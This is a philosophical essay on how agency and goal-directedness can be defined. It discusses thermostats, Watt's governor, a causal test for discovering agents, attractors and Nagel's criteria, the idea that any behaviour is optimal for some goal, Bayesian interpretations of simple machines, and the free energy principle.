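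The philosopher John Searle, quoted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), called this his all-time favourite exaggerated claim about the computer. But McCarthy's claim was more modest than it sounds. He didn't think that a thermostat understands the concept "too cold", since the structure of that sentence belongs to our language and not to the device. He conceded that we can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it, and said he chose the example partly to provoke.

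McCarthy also had criteria for ascribing beliefs to a machine. The beliefs should be as consistent as possible, change reasonably as observations come in, and lead to actions that would achieve the machine's goals. There should be no more of them than its behaviour requires. A stone gets none, because beliefs would not help explain anything it does. McCarthy found it hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to cars, though they are more complex than thermostats, so a system does not qualify by being complex.

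Ascribing beliefs has some practical value even for thermostats. They measure temperature in many ways, but the same three beliefs describe every thermostat. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house grew too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken; the controller could not shut off the hot water because a valve had stuck.

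A deflationist can accept nearly all of this. McCarthy wrote that his reasons for ascribing beliefs were all epistemological, meaning they come from limits on what we can find out and calculate. Nozick's Martians, who could predict everything from physics, would have no such limits. McCarthy showed that talk of beliefs can be useful and disciplined, but so can a map's contour lines, which are not physical features of the hill.

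Dennett, whose views McCarthy considered very similar to his own, placed the thermostat among the simplest systems that we can treat as believers. He argued that we can enrich it step by step without reaching a point where a merely apparent believer becomes a real one. This connects the thermostat to richer cases, but it leaves open whether the thermostat has any goal of its own.

The usual objection is that the thermostat has no goal of its own, because the set point belongs to the user. If someone turns the dial from 20 to 16 degrees, the thermostat will keep the room at 16 just as reliably. If it breaks and the pipes freeze, it has failed the householder, as a bad tool fails its user.

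An outside target is not enough to support this complaint, because a caretaker whose employer tells her to keep a building at 20 °C is still an agent. One difference from the thermostat is that she has her own reasons to comply, such as her wages. But nobody chooses a body temperature of about 37 °C either, and it seems wrong to say that the body maintains it for someone else's benefit. A person whose body stayed at 20 °C would die, whereas a thermostat works equally well at any setting. This suggests looking for standards that a system produces by keeping itself going.

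### Watt's governor

Dennett remarked that a thermostat's control mechanism could just as well regulate the speed of a train. In the late eighteenth century, James Watt built a governor that regulates the speed of a steam engine without a thermostat's separate sensor and switch. Eliasmith (1997) describes the mechanism in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*. The engine's flywheel turns a spindle with two hinged arms, each ending in a weight. When the engine speeds up, the weights swing outward and a linkage closes the throttle, which slows the engine. When it slows, the weights drop and the throttle opens. This keeps the speed roughly constant when the load on the engine changes.

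If we ignore friction, the weight of the arms and the pull of the linkage, the angle θ between each arm and the spindle at a steady speed satisfies

cos θ = g / (lω²),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arm and ω is the speed of the spindle in radians per second. With arms 30 centimetres long, the angle is about 34° at 60 revolutions per minute and about 62° at 80. The builder fixes the speed at which the engine settles by choosing the arms, the linkage and the valve. No part of the device stores that speed as a number or compares it with a measurement.

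The philosopher Tim van Gelder made Watt's governor famous in cognitive science with his 1995 paper *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* He contrasted the governor with an imaginary computational one that would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate a correction, adjust the valve and repeat. Watt's governor does the same job without this sequence of steps. Its arm angle and the engine's speed continuously influence each other, and van Gelder thought the mathematics of dynamical systems described this relationship better than saying that one represents the other. He suggested that minds might be more like the governor than like a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of step-by-step computation.

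If coupled dynamics is enough for cognition, then the governor has cognition, and so do the Earth and the Moon, since each continuously affects the other's motion. Van Gelder can avoid this result because his claim that cognitive systems are dynamical systems doesn't require every dynamical system to be cognitive. But he then needs another condition to distinguish the cognitive ones, and Eliasmith objects that comparing systems to the governor can't provide one. Mathematicians have defined Turing machines exactly and can prove that other systems are equivalent to them, but there is no exact standard for whether a system is "relevantly similar" to a governor.

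Philosophers also disagree about whether the governor contains a representation. Van Gelder argued in 1995 that the angle of the arms matches the speed of the flywheel only when the engine runs steadily, because the arms take time to respond to a change. But in the same paper he allowed that attractors could serve as representations in dynamical models of the mind, and Eliasmith asks why the governor would not then have representations too. William Bechtel replied to van Gelder in 1998 that the angle represents the speed, as the psychologist François Tonneau reports. Both sides accept the same equations for the governor, so solving them more accurately would not end the dispute.

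The governor shows that a device can hold a steady state without containing any description of it. Anyone who thinks a system must represent its goals can deny that the governor is an agent, but only after settling what counts as representing.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it selects actions, if its actions affected the world differently. This test depends on neither feedback nor representation. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues point out that Orseau and colleagues' method uses only a system's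 actual behaviour, so it might wrongly classify the rock as an agent.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy. With probability p it goes the way it chose, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q, and otherwise in the left-hand one. A mouse that tries to go right gets the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), either by going right when the cheese is there or by slipping left when it isn't. With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, that is 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70. Changing either probability can change which choice is best.

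| Chance of going where it meant to (p) | Chance that the cheese is on the right (q) | Chance of cheese if it tries right | Chance of cheese if it tries left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Here, the mouse's choice affects its position, which affects whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a second layer with one "mechanism" for each variable, which specifies how that variable depends on the ones before it. The mechanism for position is the iciness of the floor, p. The mechanism for getting the cheese is the cheese's placement, q. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy.

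An experimenter can then hold the other mechanisms fixed, change q from 0.9 to 0.1 and run many trials so that the mouse can learn. If the mouse switches from right to left, the experimenter draws an arrow from the placement of the cheese to the policy. Changing p in the same way adds an arrow from the iciness of the floor to the policy. The mouse must be able to learn during the trials, because moving the cheese once, without the mouse's knowledge and after it has settled on a policy, would not show whether the policy can adapt.

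Further interventions separate what the mouse is after from what is only a means to it. If the experimenter hands out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to adapt to the ice, so its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. Getting the cheese affects nothing else in the graph, so the policy must respond to the cheese's placement because the mouse is after the cheese itself. If the experimenter instead makes the mouse's position independent of its choice, the policy stops responding to the placement too, which confirms that the mouse was adapting because its choice made a difference. Kenton and colleagues therefore label the choice a decision and getting the cheese its utility, meaning what the decision optimises. In a chain of ordinary causes, where no mechanism responds to any other, the procedure finds no decisions and no agents.

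This rules out candidate goals more systematically than releasing chemicals from a pipette near a white blood cell. But it can only identify goals among the variables in the graph. If the mouse wants cheese only for its calories and the graph doesn't include calories, the procedure will still label the cheese as the goal.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct decisions and utilities under certain assumptions. One is that agents always choose the best policy available. Another is that only decisions have mechanisms that respond to other mechanisms the way the mouse's policy does. Because they assume this, their proof cannot show that everything that responds this way is an agent.

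### Testing the thermostat twice

Suppose an engineer replaces the heater with a unit that cools the room. At 19 °C the thermostat switches the unit on, the room gets colder, and the unit stays on, so the feedback is now positive instead of negative. The thermostat's signal still depends on the temperature, but its rule, "on at 19, off at 21", has not changed in response to the signal's new effect. The thermostat is therefore not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition.

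Now suppose we count the design process as part of the system. If the designers had known that the unit would cool the room, they would have built a thermostat that switches it on at 21 °C and off at 19 °C. The rule would have changed because its effects had changed, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent, even though the device on the wall is the same in both tests.

Kenton and colleagues accept both verdicts, and suggest that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. They apply the same reasoning to AI systems that learn by trial and error. The training process adapts when the effects of actions change, but the policy it produces is frozen once training ends and generally does not adapt. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, base their notion of "functional agency" on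 the same definition but exclude the thermostat because the device itself cannot adapt. They add that functional agency is autonomy in choosing the means to a given goal, and that choosing one's own goals is a stronger condition.

A slightly better thermostat would pass the test without its designers' help. It could check the room ten minutes after switching the unit on and reverse its rule if the temperature had moved the wrong way. It would then adapt to the swapped heater, although the target would still come from the dial. Its full rule, which includes the instruction to reverse, would never change, but that may not disqualify it, because the mouse's way of learning may not have changed either. Kenton and colleagues distinguish a change of policy from a passing change of state by looking at behaviour over many trials, after learning has settled, so the distinction depends on the timescale.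 MacDermott, Fox and colleagues illustrate two timescales of adaptation with a person, who can put on a coat as soon as the weather turns cold, and a species, which may need many generations to evolve thicker fur.

The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. In another of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, someone builds it, and its readings are correct or not. With all three variables in the graph, the blueprint is a decision aimed at correct readings. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, and the goal if the modeller leaves out the readings instead. Each graph is a reasonable description, so the procedure supports the claim that verdicts about agency depend partly on how an observer frames the system.

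### Borrowing agency from a designer or from evolution

Extending the test to the process that created a system helps against the inflationary objection. The same conditions would have formed the same hurricane even if its winds had done no damage to the towns in its path. But if moving toward the chemicals that bacteria give off had led white blood cells away from bacteria, natural selection would probably have favoured another response. The extended test therefore includes the cell and excludes the hurricane because of how each came about. The inflationary objection depends on the assumption that no criterion free of human psychology can separate such cases.

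The extended test also includes every useful object. A plumber who picks a rock to block a pipe would have picked a bigger one for a wider pipe, so by this test the rock together with the plumber's choice is an agent. The same is true of a spoon and of the clock that Rosenblueth and colleagues excluded. This would matter less if the test applied only to the combination, but then we would learn nothing about the rock, since the plumber was already an agent. Likewise, the thermostat seems purposeful because of how it was designed, but the goal is the designers' or the householder's, and agency requires goals of one's own.

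The white blood cell has no designer to borrow from. One option is to say that natural selection, or the lineage it acts on, is an agent. The cactus lineage passes the test on an evolutionary timescale, because its spines would change over many generations if they began to attract animals that eat it. But Dretske's distinction counts against treating even a species as a minimal agent, and biologists generally deny that natural selection aims at anything. On this option, the inflationary objection still applies, but to evolution instead of thermostats.

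The other option is to say that natural selection can give a cell a goal without having one itself. The cell has then not borrowed its goal, but we must still explain why selection gives the cell goals of its own when design gives the thermostat only other people's. The causal test cannot explain this, because it treats the two alike. If a white blood cell follows a fixed rule for moving toward certain chemicals, it fails when tested alone, as the simple thermostat does, and passes only when its history counts as part of the system. Requiring a system to adapt by itself would exclude simple thermostats, spoons and hurricanes, but it would also exclude such a cell and admit a thermostat that can reverse its own rule.

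## The ball in a bowl: stable end states as goals

The causal test could not distinguish the white blood cell's goals from the thermostat's. An older proposal defines a goal as an attractor, regardless of origins. An attractor is a state that the system settles into from many starting points and returns to after a disturbance. Anyone who can measure the system's state can check for an attractor, even if the system doesn't look purposeful, so this definition would answer the deflationist's complaint that we rely on an unreliable impression.

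The philosopher Ernest Nagel defended the best-known version. He identified two marks of goal-directed behaviour. *Plasticity* means the system can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting positions. *Persistence* means it adjusts when something would otherwise keep it from the goal. One of his examples, which Bedau discusses in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, is the concentration of water in a mammal's blood. When drinking or sweating changes the concentration, the kidneys adjust how fast they remove water from the blood and the muscles adjust how fast they release water into it, until the concentration is back near 90%.

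*Resolving teleology's false dilemma* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) illustrates the same two marks with a bacterium in water where food is spreading out from a source. The bacterium heads toward more food from any starting point (plasticity) and usually resumes its course after bumping into a grain of sand (persistence). Babcock and McShea call these marks signatures of goal-directedness, but don't define it by them. On their account, the food gradient directs the bacterium. The gradient is a "field" much larger than the bacterium, whose internal machinery would have nothing to steer by without it. They also count gravity as a field, which directs a billiard ball down into the pocket beneath it.

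### A ball that always comes back

Suppose a ball sits in a bowl of thick syrup, so that it creeps toward the bottom without overshooting. Let x be its distance to the right of the lowest point (negative on the left). To a good approximation it obeys

dx/dt = −kx,

where k is a positive number that depends on the bowl, the ball and the syrup. This is Newton's law of cooling again, with distance in place of the difference in temperature. The solution is x(t) = x₀e^(−kt), where x₀ is the starting position, so the distance halves every 0.69/k seconds. If k is 0.1 per second, a ball released 8 centimetres from the bottom is 4 centimetres away after about 7 seconds and 2 centimetres away after about 14.

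The ball has plasticity, because it approaches the bottom from either side and from any distance. It also has persistence, because it moves back towards the bottom after a push. If someone pushes it from 2 centimetres away from the bottom to 10, it is back to 5 centimetres about 7 seconds later. The bottom is an attractor and the whole bowl is its basin, so by Nagel's two marks, plasticity and persistence, the ball has the goal of resting at the bottom.

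Nagel conceded that the two marks fit nearly every process that restores an equilibrium, and that a concept this broad "would not be differentiating". So he added a third requirement, orthogonality, under which the variables that govern the system must be independent of one another. When Watt's governor is disconnected from its steam engine, any engine speed is compatible with any angle of the arms, and only the linkage makes one depend on the other. The ball fails this requirement because the laws of nature fix its pull toward the bottom once its position in the bowl is given.

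Bedau tried several ways of making this requirement precise and found a pendulum or marble counterexample to almost every one. If a goal-directed system needs two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because temperature changes the band's length. If it needs two independent restoring forces, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath qualifies. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, which each respond to the blood and not to each other. Nagel later proposed that the system's own structure must bring about the balance between disturbing and restoring forces, as the governor's linkage does. But the bowl's shape does this for the marble, which no longer returns if the bowl is broken.

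An indirect causal connection is not enough to give a system a goal, even if the connection in a marble is perhaps too direct for the marble to have one. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum that has no goal, although its length depends on something as causally remote as the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

Bedau concluded that these systems lack goals because their behavior has no value, not because they are too simple. If an animal used a marble in a bowl as an organ of balance, the marble would move exactly as before, but its movement would be good for the animal and serve one of the animal's goals. The vortex in a draining bath needs a steady supply of water to continue, but the water is not good for the vortex, which has no interests.

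Defining goals in terms of value gives a reason to exclude the ball, but it also helps the deflationist if people project value onto the world, as many philosophers think they do. Bedau replied, plausibly, that we can investigate whether water makes a plant healthier. But he left it to a theory of value to explain why plants have interests and vortices don't, which is very close to the original problem.

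### Attractors that need a supply of energy

Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, keeps the idea that goals are attractors but restricts it to attractors far from equilibrium. A system is at equilibrium when nothing has to flow through it to keep it as it is. The ball at the bottom of the bowl and tea at room temperature are both at equilibrium, but a living body is not, because it needs food and oxygen to stay at 37 °C. Heylighen argues that resilient attractors tend to form by themselves in complex networks of chemical reactions, and that these self-maintaining networks are a model of the first goal-directed systems. Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021), in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, had already sketched how this might happen.

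The restriction matters for two counterexamples in DiFrisco and Gawne's critique of biological agency. Multicellular organisms tend toward death from every starting point and despite many disturbances, but it would be odd to call death their goal. Many organisms also tend to end up touching the ground because of gravity. If that is a goal, every object with mass seems to share it. Both examples count against Nagel's two marks. Neither counts against Heylighen, since an organism needs energy to stay alive but not to stay dead or lie on the ground.

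A stable state that depends on a supply of energy is not necessarily a goal. A ping-pong ball can hover in the stream of air from a hair dryer pointed upward. It returns after a nudge and falls when the dryer stops, so its position is a far-from-equilibrium attractor. Some inflamed joints flare up again whenever treatment stops. The inflammation uses energy and comes back after a disturbance, but it is hardly a goal of the patient or the joint.

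Heylighen could answer that the hovering ball does nothing to keep the dryer running, whereas the chemical networks he describes maintain themselves. This reply is reasonable, but it uses self-maintenance, not the attractor, to distinguish the two cases. Recent accounts add similar conditions. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) says that goals arise when a system far from equilibrium gets reliable information about its surroundings and uses it to control its own survival. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, treat goals as temporary attractors and connect them, through chains of means and ends, to the self-maintenance of the whole organism. Temporary attractors suit animals better than permanent ones, since a dog stops heading for its bowl once it has eaten.

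The attractor view also has trouble with goals that a system doesn't reach. Lions usually miss the gazelle, and squirrels eat most acorns, as Babcock and McShea point out. If a system's goal were its typical outcome, an acorn's goal would be to get eaten. Heylighen's account avoids this, because he says that a system compensates for disturbances only while it stays within the basin of attraction, and an eaten acorn has left that basin. A harder case is a salmon swimming home to a stream that has dried up, which Okasha mentions in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022). The salmon seems to be trying to get home, but the end state it would settle into no longer exists.

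### Three goals for one ball

Okasha's main complaint is that goals are underdetermined. One of his cases is freshwater plankton that rise and sink over the day. The philosopher Larry Wright thought their goal was constant light, since they respond to artificial lamps, and that the function of this behaviour was to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha thinks they probably benefit by avoiding predators. Their response to lamps shows which cue they use, but not whether they are after the light itself or something that light usually indicates.

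We can state rival goals for the ball in syrup exactly. If we pretend that the ball chooses its velocity v at each moment, each of the following goals makes v = −kx the right choice everywhere in the bowl, except that the third doesn't specify a velocity for a ball already at the bottom.

1. **Get to the bottom without hurrying.** The ball pays k²x² + v² per second, so it pays both for being away from the bottom and for moving fast, and it wants the smallest total bill. The rate k²x² + v² equals (v + kx)² − 2kxv. The second part, −2kxv, adds up to kx₀² on any path that ends at the bottom, however the ball gets there. The first part is never negative, and it is zero when v = −kx, so no other way of moving costs less.
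2. **Lose height now.** The ball doesn't care where it ends up. At each moment it wants to lose height as fast as it can, less a charge for speed, so it makes kxv + ½v² as small as possible. The answer is again v = −kx.
3. **Halve the distance every 0.69/k seconds, and never arrive.** A ball that obeys the equation gets closer for ever without quite reaching the bottom, so it achieves this perfectly. Arriving would be a failure.

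Reaching the bottom is the ball's aim under the first goal, a side effect under the second and a very bad outcome under the third. But all three goals lead to the same predictions about how the ball will move in this bowl, even after a push, so watching it for longer would not help us choose between them.

We might be able to tell the two goals apart in a bowl with a shallow dip and a deep one. A ball with the first goal might climb out of the shallow dip to reach the deep one, while a ball with the second would stay where it was, as real balls do. But we can rescue the first goal by redefining it as reaching the bottom of whichever dip the ball is in. We rescued devices in the grid the same way.

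Processes such as a tadpole's development, a salmon's migration and the regulation of body temperature have little in common beyond reliably reaching an end point. Okasha thinks that unless they also share something internal, such as a state that represents the goal and helps to bring it about, we should accept that people project goal-directedness onto them. He also gives a good reason for looking inside. *Portia* spiders make long detours to reach their prey, sometimes losing sight of it on the way, and appear to scan the route in advance. Experiments showed that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view, but someone who observed only the detours could easily credit them with a plan.

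### Every policy is optimal for some goal

The ball's third goal is an instance of a general trick. Take any policy.

- Let the reward be 1 whenever the system takes the action that its policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise.
- The policy then earns 1 at every step and no policy can earn more, so it is optimal.

If the policy is random, we can reward every action it might take, and the argument still works. The argument applies to any system, so even a rock that stays still counts as perfectly successful at staying still. Dennett's lectern raised the same problem.

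These two lines prove that if an agent is anything that acts optimally for some goal, then everything with a policy is an agent. This is the main premise of the inflationary objection, applied to one neutral criterion of agency.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) show that it doesn't help to require a goal for which the system's behaviour is the only optimal one. They describe a system purely by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and pair it with an imagined environment that includes a success signal. The goal they attribute to the system is to make the signal occur at least once. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they prove that a system's behaviour is the only optimal one for some such environment if and only if the behaviour is deterministic.

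One half of the proof uses a stricter version of the trick, imagining an environment where success becomes permanently impossible if the system ever departs from its actual behaviour. The other half concerns systems that act at random. If tossing a coin to choose between left and right is optimal, then always going left must be equally good, because an average can't be higher than all the values in it. So a system that tosses a coin is never the only optimal one.

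As a test of agency, this would have the strange result of counting the ball in syrup as an agent but not a bacterium. The ball is deterministic, at least in our equation, so some goal singles out its behaviour. A bacterium swims in straight runs separated by tumbles that turn it in random directions, and it climbs the food gradient by making its runs longer when they take it towards more food. Because the tumbles are random, no goal singles out the bacterium's behaviour.

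The result changes if we compare a system only with others that have the same limitations. Suppose a driver has to take the second of two identical exits and can't remember whether she has passed the first. If she always leaves at an exit, she takes the first one, and if she never does, she misses both. If she tosses a fair coin at each exit, she succeeds with probability ½ × ½ = ¼, which is better than any other driver without memory can do. McGregor and colleagues use a version of this problem. Something similar might be true of bacteria.

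A bacterium's lack of memory is a fact about the bacterium, so this repair doesn't obviously depend on the observer, but someone still has to decide which facts count as limitations. If every physical fact about a system counts, then what the system does is uniquely optimal because no other behavior is possible for it. So far, McGregor and colleagues' framework shows which attributions are permissible but doesn't rank them. They suspect that an account of limited rationality might show which are better, and say they have only begun to develop one.

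### Beliefs that follow Bayes' rule

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, require both a goal that fits the system's behaviour and internal states that work as beliefs, so they look inside the system, as Okasha recommends. Dennett asked whether treating something as a rational agent improves our predictions. Biehl and Virgo instead assume that we already know how the system works, and ask whether we can consistently read its states as beliefs and its outputs as rational choices.

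They consider machines that receive an input at each step, change their internal state in response, and produce an output that depends only on that state. To interpret such a machine as an agent, we must supply three things: an imagined world with hidden states and a rule for how they change and produce inputs, a reward for each action in each hidden state, and a map from each internal state of the machine to a belief about the hidden state, expressed as probabilities. The interpretation is consistent if it passes two checks.

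- When an input takes the machine from one internal state to another, the belief assigned to the new state must be the one that Bayes' rule gives, starting from the old belief and the input.
- In every internal state, the machine's output must be the action that earns the most reward in the long run, given the belief assigned to that state.

Imagine a robot that faces two doors. In each round, it hears a chime from the left or the right. It has two internal states, L and R. A chime from the left puts it in L and a chime from the right puts it in R, whichever state it was in before. It opens the left door in L and the right door in R.

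One interpretation is that the robot wants a prize, which lies behind one of the doors. Someone places the prize afresh at random in each round, and the chime comes from the prize's side 80% of the time. We read L as "the prize is on the left with probability 80%" and R as "the prize is on the left with probability 20%". Before each chime the two sides are equally likely, so after a chime from the left the probability that the prize is there should be

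(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

That is the belief we assigned to L. By symmetry, a chime from the right gives 0.2, as required. Opening the door on the likelier side wins 80% of the time and opening the other wins 20%, so the second check also passes and the interpretation is consistent.

Now suppose that the prize tends to stay where it is, and changes sides between rounds only 10% of the time. If the robot is in L, the prize is on the left with probability 0.8. In the next round, before the chime, that probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A second chime from the left should raise it to

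(0.74 × 0.8) / (0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2) ≈ 0.92.

But the robot is still in L, which is supposed to mean 0.8. For every change the robot can make, the table gives the probability under Bayes' rule that the prize is on the left.

| State before | Chime | State after | If the prize is placed afresh each round | If the prize usually stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | left | L | 80% | 92% |
| R | left | L | 80% | 58% |
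| L | right | R | 20% | 42% |
| R | right | R | 20% | 8% |

In the last column, L would have to mean both 92% and 58%. Choosing other percentages for L and R wouldn't help, because if the prize tends to stay, earlier chimes are evidence about where it is, and the robot keeps no record of them. The second interpretation is therefore inconsistent, although the robot's choice of door would be sensible in both worlds.

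This answers part of the deflationary objection, because facts about the robot limit which beliefs an observer can attribute to it. The robot has two states and forgets, so nobody can consistently say both that it thinks the prize tends to stay and that it treats the chime as fairly reliable evidence. If attributing beliefs only expressed the observer's convenience, an observer could attribute whatever was convenient.

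### What consistency leaves open

The robot still has many consistent interpretations. We could say that it wants to avoid an alarm behind one door, rather than find a prize, and that the chime comes from the safe side 80% of the time. The arithmetic is the same, so the robot's internal states fit both interpretations.

Different combinations of beliefs and goals can also explain the same action. Suppose a stranded sailor has fired a flare, and there is a 90% chance that a ship saw it. Waving a lamp would get her noticed a second time if a ship did see the flare, but only a foghorn will get her noticed if none did. She should sound the horn, because being noticed twice is no better than being noticed once. One onlooker could say that she is sure the flare failed, and another that she thinks it probably worked but has no use for a second success. McGregor and colleagues analyse an abstract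 problem with this structure, and prove that both kinds of description are always available for optimal systems without limitations. They regard having several permissible interpretations as a strength, since they agree with Dennett that taking the intentional stance is optional, but it is a defeat for anyone who hoped to discover the system's own goal.

The robot also doesn't need to face a prize, an alarm or even a pair of doors. Biehl and Virgo require beliefs to be consistent but not necessarily correct, so whether an interpretation passes depends only on the machine. This is partly sensible, because an agent can reason well from a mistaken picture of the world, but it also makes the triviality trick possible again.

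For any deterministic machine, we can imagine a world with one hidden state for each of the machine's internal states. This world is the machine's twin and responds to every input exactly as the machine does. We interpret each internal state as certainty that the twin is in the matching state. Each input determines the next state, so these beliefs always agree with Bayes' rule. We then set the reward to 1 for the output the machine produces in that state and 0 for any other, so both checks succeed. If we treat the ball in syrup as a machine that moves in small steps, with pushes as inputs and velocity as output, it is consistently interpretable as knowing where its twin is and wanting to move exactly as the twin does.

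The consistency check can therefore help answer the inflationary objection if we ask which consistent interpretations a system has, but not if we ask only whether it has one. A machine can be interpreted as tracking a prize over many rounds only if its internal states preserve the relevant evidence, and most machines don't have such states. To define agency this way, we would have to say which imagined worlds are too contrived to count, and base that judgement on facts about the system.

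The check is also too strict in requiring exact Bayesian updating. It rejects an otherwise natural interpretation of an animal whose beliefs change in roughly the right way. Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that approximate updating is outside their definition, and they don't claim that all agents are rational or have beliefs.

Okasha wanted an inner state that represents the goal and helps to explain the behaviour. Biehl and Virgo tie beliefs to internal states, but the goal remains outside the machine, because the reward is part of the interpretation and the machine never observes it. Their agent is therefore a pair consisting of a system and a problem that the system can be interpreted as solving. A deflationist can accept every theorem about such pairs and still say that the observer supplied the problem.

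One way to exclude the invisible twin is to require that a system's beliefs concern its actual surroundings. The free energy principle describes physical systems as if they were inferring the causes of their inputs. Biehl and Virgo note that research on this principle derives a system's model of its world from the real environment. This leaves the observer with less to choose, but the system can no longer have a mistaken model.

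## Flames, hurricanes and pendulums: the free energy principle

A candle flame helps to keep itself alight. Its heat melts the wax and vaporises the liquid that the wick draws up. The vapour burns and gives off more heat, and the hot gas rises and pulls in fresh air from below. A ping-pong ball hovering over a hair dryer, by contrast, does nothing to keep the dryer running. The flame keeps its shape for hours, and regains it after a light draught, even though new molecules constantly replace the ones that make it up.

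A hurricane gets its energy from the heat of the sea. Water evaporates from the warm surface, and the moist air rises and cools until the vapour condenses. Condensation releases heat, which makes the air rise faster and lowers the pressure beneath it. More air rushes in, the Earth's rotation turns the inflow into a spiral, and the stronger winds evaporate more water. The storm weakens when it reaches land or cold water and loses that heat.

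Flames and hurricanes are both dissipative structures, the chemist Ilya Prigogine's name for patterns that exist only while energy flows through them and spreads out as heat. They obey the second law of thermodynamics, even though they may seem to defy it. Under this law, the disorder, or entropy, of an isolated system tends to grow. A burning candle turns compact wax into hot gas that mixes with the air, which creates far more disorder than the flame's orderly shape removes. Living things obey the law in the same way, and Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues point out in *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2023) that they obey it exceptionally well.

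Flames and hurricanes keep themselves going for a while, so a definition of agency that required only this would count them as agents. Requiring them to last longer wouldn't solve the problem, since a hurricane can last for more than a week and many white blood cells live for only a few days. Persistence is more useful for deciding what counts as one thing. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) defines a thing as a pattern in which every part makes every other part more probable. Soap bubbles qualify, but Biehl doesn't count them as agents, because an agent must also act, perceive and pursue goals. Supporters of the free energy principle conclude much more from persistence. They argue that whatever lasts will seem to be inferring what goes on around it.

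### Inside, outside and the blanket between

The British neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed the principle as a theory of the brain and later extended it to physical systems in general. In *Life as we know it* (2013), he sorted the states of the world into four groups. For a white blood cell, they might be these:

- External states are everything outside the cell, such as the position of a bacterium.
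- Sensory states, such as those of the receptors on the cell's surface, respond to the outside and affect the inside.
- Internal states are the chemistry inside the cell.
- Active states, such as those of the protein filaments that push the cell forward, respond to the inside and affect the outside.

The inside and the outside influence each other only through the sensory and active states. These form a Markov blanket if, once we know their values, the inside tells us nothing more about the outside. In symbols, with μ for the internal states, η for the external states and b for the blanket,

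p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) × p(η | b).

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" for networks of variables, where a blanket need not be a physical boundary. Suppose a woman in a windowless office decides whether to take her umbrella only by asking a colleague about the weather. Over a year, she tends to take it when it rains. But on days when the colleague reports rain, she is just as likely to take it when the report is wrong as when it is right. The report is a Markov blanket between the weather and her decision.

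Friston expects Markov blankets, such as the surface of a cell, to be almost inevitable because many forces act only over short distances, so distant things can affect each other only through what lies between them. But he also wrote in 2013 that a candle flame cannot have a Markov blanket, because the gas streaming from its surface destroys any pattern of molecular interactions almost at once. The theory then excluded at least one of the troublesome cases.

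### From staying typical to seeming to infer

The ball in syrup shows where the appearance of inference comes from. Suppose random jolts keep knocking the ball about. It spends most of its time near the bottom of the bowl, and the probability of finding it at distance x from the bottom follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The *surprise* of a state is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, which here is x²/(2σ²) plus a constant. The slope of the surprise at x is x/σ². Apart from the jolts, the ball's velocity is −kx, which equals −kσ² times this slope, so the ball tends to move toward less surprising states.

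Any system that keeps returning to its typical states must, on average, move from improbable states to probable ones, so the ball's movement toward probable states is not evidence of what it wants. In more complicated systems, part of the motion also circulates among equally probable states, as a winding path goes round a mountain while it climbs. Physicists call this circulation solenoidal flow.

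The Markov blanket also lets us read internal states as beliefs about external states. Each state of the blanket has a corresponding average internal state and a probability distribution over external states, so we can read the internal state as a belief with that distribution. Suppose the cell is usually in a certain chemical state when a receptor responds, and a bacterium is nearby in 80% of the moments when the receptor responds. We then read that chemical state as the belief that a bacterium is nearby with probability 80%. Ramstead and colleagues stress that "belief" here means only a probability distribution, not that the cell holds anything to be true.

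Variational free energy measures how well such a belief fits what the system senses. (The name comes from thermodynamics, but it is a different quantity.) Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, write it as the surprise plus a measure of error. If we leave out the active states for simplicity, the formula is

F = −ln p(s) + Σ q(η) ln [q(η) / p(η | s)].

Here s is what the system senses, q is the belief we read from its internal state, and p(η | s) is the belief Bayes' rule would give. The sum runs over the possible external states and is zero when q equals p(η | s) and positive otherwise, so the free energy is never smaller than the surprise.

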